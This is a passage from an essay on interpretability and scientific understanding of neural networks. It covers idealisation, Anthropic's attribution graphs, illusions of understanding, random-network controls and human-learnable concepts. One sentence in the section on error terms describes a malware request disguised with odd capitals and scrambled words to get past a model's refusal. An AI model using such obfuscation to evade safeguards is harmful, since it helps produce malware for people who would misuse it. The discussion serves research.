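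On this view, a network that sorts holiday photographs can be transparent enough for its users even if none of its parts represents anything they recognise. But a neuroscientist who uses the same network to study vision needs to know which of its parts correspond to something in the brain. Once the purpose is fixed, whether the network is opaque is a matter of fact, because it depends on whether people can find out what they need to know.

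Mechanistic interpretability mainly addresses functional opacity, what-opacity and inference-opacity, because it tries to recover the algorithm that training produced and the features it uses. But a circuit usually accounts for one narrow behaviour, so finding one explains only a small part of what the network does. Engineers also still need hardware checks and logs when a particular run goes wrong.

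Training-opacity also mostly remains. Researchers can examine copies of a network saved during training, as Nanda and colleagues did when they watched the circular method for addition form. But they generally cannot recover the order of the training examples from the finished parameters. Even a complete record of that order would not explain why training led to one pair of circles and frequencies rather than another.

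## Simplified explanations of a network

Any explanation of a large network has to leave things out, and many describe the network as simpler than it is. Scientists deliberately do the same when they explain gases, economies and animals. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that makes a model or explanation easier to use. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation that contains idealisations can give real understanding.

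### Molecules that do not exist

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin on this assumption: "There are no such molecules". Yet a student who learns the law seems to understand gases better.

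The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules, reflected in the constant a, and the space they take up, reflected in b. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. So physicists know which effects the ideal gas law leaves out and when those effects are small enough to ignore.

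Khalifa holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so on his view the assumption about molecules can't be part of what the student understands. He can still say the student knows that the size of molecules and the attraction between them hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Henk de Regt do not require every part of an explanation to be true. For Elgin, an obvious falsehood can help by drawing attention to what makes no difference.

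Potochnik thinks that idealisations can help even when they leave out things that make a difference. Vampire bats share blood with other bats that failed to feed, and biologists have explained this with a model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. Sexual reproduction and chance affect which traits spread among real bats, but including them would make the benefit of returning favours harder to see.

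Both sides would tell the student not to use the ideal gas law for the quarter-litre container. On either view, people who rely on an idealisation need a reason to think that what it omits does not affect the answer to their question.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics think that simplified explanations of networks are just plausible stories. They mainly criticize methods that build a simpler model of a network after it has given an output. One of these, LIME, varies an input many times, records the network's output for each variant, and fits a weighted sum to the results, prioritizing variants close to the original. If a network's output led to a loan refusal, for example, the weights might indicate that income mattered most. Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that such methods give only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they supply for a network's output need not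 be the actual ones.

Fleisher states the objection as an argument. The stand-in computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. A model with both flaws probably does not give much understanding, so the stand-in does not either. Fleisher accepts that stand-ins have both flaws but replies that the ideal gas law has them too.

Fleisher suggests three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealisation rather than a mistake: it simplifies the model, it marks what makes no difference, and it focuses attention on a pattern that people care about. He finds all three in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple, it greys out the unimportant parts of a picture, and it concentrates on small changes, which a loan applicant might be able to make. He adds that the signs can mislead and that a stand-in must also predict well.

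A simplified explanation of a network can mislead. For a network that computes exclusive-or, the linear model that best fits the four cases gives both inputs a weight of zero and always outputs 0.5. This suggests that neither input matters, although changing either one alone always changes the network's output. The poor fit reveals the error in this case, but a simplified model of a larger network could fit well on the tested inputs and still be wrong about what matters.

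Physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero because they have evidence that it is negligible in a thin gas. But when LIME gives a feature zero weight, we still need evidence that the feature had little effect on the network's decision. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP, a similar method, can disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision, and that good explanations of this kind may be rare at present. His reply shows that a simplified model can give understanding despite being false in detail, but not that any particular model does.

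Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to mechanistic interpretability in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that features, circuits and graphs are stand-ins too, and that people can mistake the explainer's concepts for the model's own. Anthropic's attribution graphs are a good test because the researchers measured much of what their stand-in leaves out.

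### Building a replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for making the graphs. Because single units are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, the parts of a transformer's layers that work on each position separately. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has far more units than the MLPs but uses very few at a time. The researchers call these units features because many respond to one recognisable thing.

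Each feature computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer. If the sum is below a threshold, the feature is inactive. Otherwise it contributes to estimates of the MLP's output at that layer and every later one. Training reduces the sum of the error in these estimates and a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use many features at once, and the result might be no easier to interpret than the original units.

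The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the normalised error of its estimates was 21.7%. The largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

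To study a particular prompt, the researchers then correct the replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' estimate of it. If an MLP adds 5 to some activation and the features account for 4.2 of it, the error term supplies the other 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, at their values in the original model.

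The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee a match even if the features were useless. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt for which the error terms were computed, since they are different for every input.

### From a prompt to a graph

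An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output token. Arrows show how much one node contributes to another. An arrow's strength is the activation of the first node multiplied by a weight, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature for Texas, it contributes 2. If the Texas feature's total input is 4, half of it comes from the Dallas feature.

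Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. To measure a node's influence on the output, it multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output, then adds the results. If Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 40% of the input to the answer, then Dallas has a 20% influence on the answer through that path. The program keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows.

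Researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play similar roles. Error terms get no label. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so researchers can't trace an explanation back past them.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have derived "Texas" as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

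In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that skips the Texas features.

The team tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

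This swap would probably not work if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The result supports the claim that something in the original model stands for the state and affects which capital the model names. Khalifa could accept this claim as knowledge, even though the 30 million features are not parts of the original model. Elgin could add that the simplified graph made the claim easy to find.

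But some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is automatic. With attention fixed, changing one feature is almost certain to affect the next as its arrow indicates, because the arrow and the effect both follow from the same weights. Effects further along and in the output are the real test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features on 20 prompts and found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more after that.

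The researchers often had to set features to the negative of their normal values, or beyond, to change the network's answer, and they usually reported the layers where the effect was largest. The experiments therefore support the outline of an explanation better than its details.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

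### What the graphs leave out

The pruned nodes are the closest match to the intermolecular forces that the ideal gas law ignores, because the program measures each node's influence before removing it. But together they can account for a fifth of the total influence, and the measurement is only as reliable as the replacement model.

The published diagrams also omit features that the network needs. When it adds 36 and 59, for instance, many active features represent only that the prompt is about maths, and the diagrams leave these out, much as the model of bats leaves out sex. The omission is harmless if we want to know why the network answers 95 rather than 94, but not if we want to know why it gives a number at all.

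Other simplifications change the steps themselves. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a per-layer transcoder, which has separate features for each layer. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. In two graphs of a single prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with the per-layer transcoder and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does repeat the step, the graph doesn't match the network's internal steps and so lacks explanatory faithfulness. It could mislead someone who wanted to intervene in a middle layer.

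The labels that researchers give to features are also simplifications. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums, and they found that some labels they had based only on examples of text were wrong. They had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for features that concern, say, refusing a request.

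Error terms are the hardest omission to defend because researchers know the size of an error term but not what it contains. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law, by contrast, knows what it ignores. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with odd capitals and scrambled words. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

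Fixing the attention patterns can also remove what needs explaining. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model took the answer from option B, but not why it attended to that option. To explain this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke the attention scores down into pairs of features. They found "correct answer" features on option B that drew attention to it, and interventions on these features supported the explanation. However, they had to replace the transcoder with a method in which contributions through the MLPs are no longer simply additive, so the results may be more specific to one prompt.

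### Completeness against intelligibility

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, and not from error terms or pruned nodes. They pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, to four different sizes:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
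| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

A person might be able to keep 27 nodes in mind at once, but a graph with only those nodes misses about two-fifths of the input. Raising completeness to 0.87 takes almost nine times as many nodes, and the larger graph still explains only a single token. Barez and colleagues recommend testing an explanation's completeness separately from its usefulness to people. They warn that researchers who focus mainly on usefulness reward explanations for being persuasive.

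Better transcoders ease this trade-off. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set one limit on the number of active features for the whole model, and the division among layers is learned in training. On the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, this left 27.07% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 32.17% for the type of transcoder Anthropic used, and required 20% fewer active features. The graphs also became more complete. Most of the reduction in unexplained variation came from using a fixed number of active features, since giving every layer the same number already lowered the figure to 27.64%. In the hardest layers, in the middle of the model, about 40% remained unexplained.

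*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library, reports a completeness of about 0.95 for two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Such scores do not measure how well a stand-in would do without its error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates how closely the features match the MLPs' outputs (reconstruction) from how closely the whole stand-in matches the model (replacement).

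Another approach is to simplify the network instead of the explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attention's contribution to an arrow took 16.1 times as many links between positions in ordinary GPT-2 as in the sparser model. Researchers then have less to leave out of the explanation, but their findings describe the simplified network and may not apply to the original.

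Adding features to a transcoder does not solve the problem, because larger transcoders tend to have more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have had a single feature for the word, but it would have captured less of the model's computation.

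Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", which raises the question of how far a network's computation can be compressed. When their method works, a trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a pruned graph in one to two hours, not counting experiments to check it. At one graph per token, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours.

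## Telling understanding from the feeling of understanding

Lindsey and colleagues counted how often attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight, but they also intervened on the model to check their explanations. Such checks are necessary because people can feel that they understand something when they do not. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) treats understanding as an ability, which people demonstrate by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do or explaining it to others. The feeling of understanding rewards curiosity and signals when we can stop looking for information, but people can have either the feeling or the ability without the other.

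### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this mismatch in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they taught people a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each that required knowing how it works, and read an expert's explanation.

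Participants also re-rated their original understanding along the way. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge less when asked about film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the result. Other researchers have since reported the illusion in experts and in children.

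Keil suggested several causes. People rarely have to give explanations, so they get little practice at noticing when they can't. They may also mistake what they can read off an object's visible parts for knowledge they already have. Someone looking at an attribution graph could make the same mistake about connections they couldn't reproduce without the graph in front of them.

Another cause is confusion between levels. A person who knows what a car's brakes do may assume they also know how the brakes do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" covers both, since someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. People could make the same mistake with a group of features labeled "Texas", because the label describes what the group represents but not how the network computes it.

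### Scientists and their tools

Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to this illusion too, though he offers this as a hypothesis to test because he found little research on scientists. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and unlike Keil's participants, they have no expert's answer to compare with their own. They also have to rely on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they cannot judge.

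Some of the sources of error Ylikoski lists apply directly to research on neural networks. Scientists may think they are explaining an event when they are only collecting facts about its causes, many of which make no difference to their original question. They may also mistake understanding a difficult theory for understanding its subject. A researcher who has spent months learning to read transcoder features, for instance, may understand the transcoder much better than the language model. Ylikoski recommends stating exactly what an explanation is meant to explain, preferably as a contrast, such as why a network answers 95 rather than 94.

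In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who treat AI tools as research partners may overestimate how deeply they understand a subject. These scientists may also believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or that a tool has no point of view when it reflects its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in science, but they argue that more accurate models would not remove these risks and that more humanlike ones might increase them.

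In experiments, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, was difficult or came with a heavy workload. Scientific research often meets all of these conditions. The experiments make it plausible that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding, but they don't show how common such illusions are, because they measured trust. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that illusions may also arise because people feel they already know whatever they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI.

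### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording warned neuroscientists about their field's methods in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They applied standard techniques from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip. Engineers had designed every part of the chip, so Jonas and Kording could compare their findings with how it actually worked.

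"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games. If the chip had been a brain, a researcher might have concluded that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were responsible for that game. But a transistor is a simple switch used in basic operations, and none is specific to a game. The paper's methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

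A method that fails on a microprocessor could still work on a brain, but the study shows that an intervention can have a real and repeatable effect and still lead people to the wrong explanation. No engineer can supply the right explanation for a trained network, but if the network is small enough, researchers can check every possible explanation of a certain kind.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

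Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on the exclusive-or task. Their example network has two hidden layers of three units each, a little larger than the nine-parameter network. They looked for explanations made of logic gates, simple operations such as AND (both inputs are on) and OR (at least one is on).

One of their methods starts by finding circuits. They ran each possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every unit that were consistent with the units' activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 gate assignments each, or more than 45,000 explanations of a single network.

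The other method starts with an algorithm. The researchers wrote exclusive-or as a formula, such as "at least one is on, and not both", and looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

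Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

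These counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the explanations barely differ. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit. In two of these, one unit represents "not both inputs are on" and another represents "neither is on". The two readings differ only over whether a later unit is on when at least one of these is true or just copies the first unit. This makes a difference only if the units indicate both that both inputs are on and that neither is, which cannot happen unless someone intervenes. Other explanations of that network use the same units but reverse the labels, so that a unit detects "both on" in one and "not both on" in the other.

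Other differences matter more. In the same network, two units can each compute "at least one is on". Someone who thought only one of them mattered would be wrong about what happens when a researcher changes the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a simpler case of this kind. A network copies its single input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all give the right output every time. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the first two are the same size. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas anyone who believed that only B mattered would predict 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both. In a large network, researchers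 do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. If people only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues also accept that results from tiny networks may not apply to language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

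This reply works for explanations that agree about every intervention we care about, but it does not make the feeling of insight more reliable. A researcher who found any one of the 45,000 explanations would see its parts fit together perfectly and have no reason to suspect the others existed.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on the photographs, because it had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will give a positive result when there is no effect.

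*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system with no relevant mechanism. In interpretability, the obvious example of such a system is an untrained network, which has random parameters and so cannot have learned anything. Yet Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce features that look interpretable in random transformers.

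The paper also reports experiments with probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One experiment used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random parameters. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

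A random network can score well because its input already contains most of what the probe needs. Random layers scramble the information about which words are in a sentence without destroying it, so a probe can learn to recover it. This makes a successful probe poor evidence that the trained layers computed the information, but it does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. When the researchers tested for parts of speech instead, using 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

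A third experiment did find an effect of training. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The new experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model. These embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates on their own. Passing them through layers with random parameters reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, clearly less than in the trained model's final layers. The model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

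Comparing a trained network with random ones takes little compute. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks and none that score as well, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy, depending on what they want to rule out.

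*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers researchers who would rather improve the methods than add statistics by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, are already statistical remedies. It argues that researchers who believe each network has one true algorithm especially need evidence that singles it out. For those who care only whether an explanation is useful, testing usefulness without a comparison can also be misleading. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

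Beating a random network is still a low standard, as the paper acknowledges. This comparison would not help anyone choose between the 45,000 circuit interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for their example, because they all describe the same trained network.

### Questions about facts, reasons and changes

If the feeling of understanding is unreliable, we can instead test what people can do. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test. It develops an idea from De Regt, a co-author, that people who understand a theory can foresee its consequences. The proposal treats understanding as a matter of degree and applies the same standard to people, AI systems and people using AI systems. What someone feels or has in their head does not affect the score.

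The test has three levels. "What" questions ask for facts, "why" questions ask for explanations, and "what if" questions ask what would be different if something changed. The table has one question of each kind about the nine-parameter exclusive-or network, which outputs h1 − 2·h2.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is h2 when both inputs are on? | 1 |
| Why | Why is the output 0 rather than 2 when both inputs are on? | The network counts two inputs, then subtracts two because h2 has detected both |
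| What if | What would the network output if the bias of h2 were 0 instead of −1? | Minus the number of inputs that are on |

With the new bias, h2 counts the inputs just as h1 does, so the network outputs the count minus twice the count. Someone who had memorised the network's activations could answer only the "what" question. Someone who had memorised the sentence about counting could probably answer the "why" question too, but might not know what the new bias would do.

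A reviewer objected that "what if" questions would be enough, since anyone who can answer them can also explain. Barman and colleagues reply that a person may be able to explain something without being able to predict the effect of a change. That person understands less, but still understands something, and would get no credit on a test with only "what if" questions, which are the hardest. They want experts in each field to write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. They admit it is hard to say what score would count as sufficient understanding.

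The test suits neural networks in one respect. Scientists often do not know the right answer to a "what if" question, but anyone with a copy of a network can find it by changing the network and running it. This is also a weakness, because a person could answer the question about the bias by recalculating all four cases without understanding anything. A test of what people understand without help would have to rule out exact calculation, as De Regt's criterion does.

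Barman and colleagues also suggest measuring teaching by testing a student before and after a lesson, using different questions on the same material. Researchers can evaluate an explanation of a network the same way, by checking whether people predict the network's behaviour better after seeing the explanation.

### Do explanations improve predictions?

Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with it, minus the probability that they do so without it. If people are right about 60% of new inputs without the explanation and 70% with it, its usefulness is 0.1. The paper also proposes similar measures for whether an explanation helps people fix errors and whether different people interpret it the same way.

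Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an experiment of this kind in 2020 with five types of explanation, including LIME, for models that classified text or tables of data. They found clear evidence that the explanations improved participants' predictions in very few cases, one of which was LIME with tables. Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not predict which ones helped. Rozenblit and Keil found the same gap between feeling and ability with zippers.

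People who can predict a model's outputs don't necessarily use it well, either. In 2021 experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the workings of a simple model predicted its outputs better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Both studies tested much simpler explanations than attribution graphs, so they don't show whether a graph would help anyone predict a language model.

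### Standards for a claim about a network

Barez and colleagues include human predictions in a broader scheme for evaluating interpretability research. They complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures and don't compare new methods with simple alternatives. They want every study to report on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
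| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Compare the scores with the results of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Measure how much variation they leave unexplained |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with reworded inputs or a new random starting point |
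| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Remove them, then keep only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Compare people's predictions with and without it |

The test of causal validity would catch the mistake about the network with two copies of its input. Every output stays correct whether we keep only unit A or remove only unit A, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Only A and B together are both sufficient and necessary. But removing or keeping units cannot show which logic gate a unit computes, so many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues found would get identical scores.

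The scheme also lacks a control that the work on random networks could provide. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a finding with random directions or randomly chosen parts, but both belong to the trained model. To learn what training contributed, researchers also need to run the whole analysis on an untrained model.

*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends another safeguard, preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. It also notes that all scientific explanations are incomplete. An incomplete explanation of a network is therefore not an illusion as long as its users know its limits, and a failed prediction is one of the best ways to find them.

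Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. Experiments with people are especially slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. An explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor or a chemist, and vice versa.

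## Human concepts and the concepts a network learns

People may fail to learn from an explanation of a network because it is badly written, because they lack the background, or because the network relies on concepts unlike any of theirs. The explanations of the nine-parameter network and of the network that adds on a circle used ideas people already had, such as counting and rotation. No one has shown that more capable networks can also be explained with familiar ideas.

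### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything that is important for such a network's behaviour. In the weak version, they can understand most of it, measured perhaps by how much of the variation in behaviour they can explain. Both versions cover only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If the class contained only the systems that people can understand, the principle would be trivially true.

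They say that they offer no arguments for the principle and invite others to prove or refute it. However, their view that a network generalises by picking up real regularities gives some reason for hope. Regularities make a shorter description possible, and understanding something is closely related to having a short description of it. But they acknowledge that a shorter description can be no easier to understand than the original, as with a zip file.

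Following the physicist David Deutsch, they also compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can similarly understand any other mind of the same class. The strong version allows people plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The comparison is suggestive, but a person could simulate a language model by working out its next token by hand and still not understand it.

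If most of a network's important concepts were beyond human understanding, researchers could not explain most of its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that researchers, including those who hope to make AI safer, should consider changing direction if even the weak version of the principle is disproved. People can eventually learn whatever machines discover if the principle is true, but otherwise they may have to live in a world built on knowledge that no person has. Narrower projects depend on the principle less, since an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour needs to understand only the concepts behind it.

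### Familiar, learnable and alien concepts

A network's concept may be familiar, like "both inputs are on", or learnable, meaning that nobody has it yet but someone could acquire it. It may also be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien, meaning that it affects the network's behaviour but no person could ever grasp it, and only concepts of this kind threaten the principle.

Researchers can use probes to find a familiar concept in a network and interventions to check that the network uses it. To show that people can learn a concept, someone has to teach it to them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a machine concept is any property that some function of the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to the firing of a particular unit. The paper suggests testing people's grasp of a concept by asking them to predict it for new examples.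 Judging a machine by what it can teach people is an older idea, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces to Donald Michie. In 1988, he reserved the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning systems that can teach people what they have learned.

People's failure to learn a concept does not show that it is alien, because the teaching may have been poor or the learners unprepared. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares how well people handle new cases after studying examples alone and after studying a machine's explanations. It finds that explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy that a machine had learned. It also describes an earlier approach that did help people learn but required an expert's work in each new domain. Showing that a concept is alien would require both an argument about the limits of human minds and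 evidence that the concept exceeds them.

### Looking for the wrong human concept

Concepts can also look foreign because researchers have described them badly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games without showing it the rules or a board. In Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own.

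Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look for a single direction, did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, so the model seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these probes were almost always right. Both teams also altered the model's record of the board, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

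The first linear probes failed because they tested for "black" and "white", while the network encoded "mine" and "yours", which are just as familiar to people. A failure to find human concepts in a network is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are foreign.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. Perhaps any strong player, human or not, has to develop these concepts. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have some concepts that human players lack.

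### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v among the network's activations that satisfied

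v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on a rejected one. Such a direction might represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases. With the inequality reversed, it might represent something that the plan avoids. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero.

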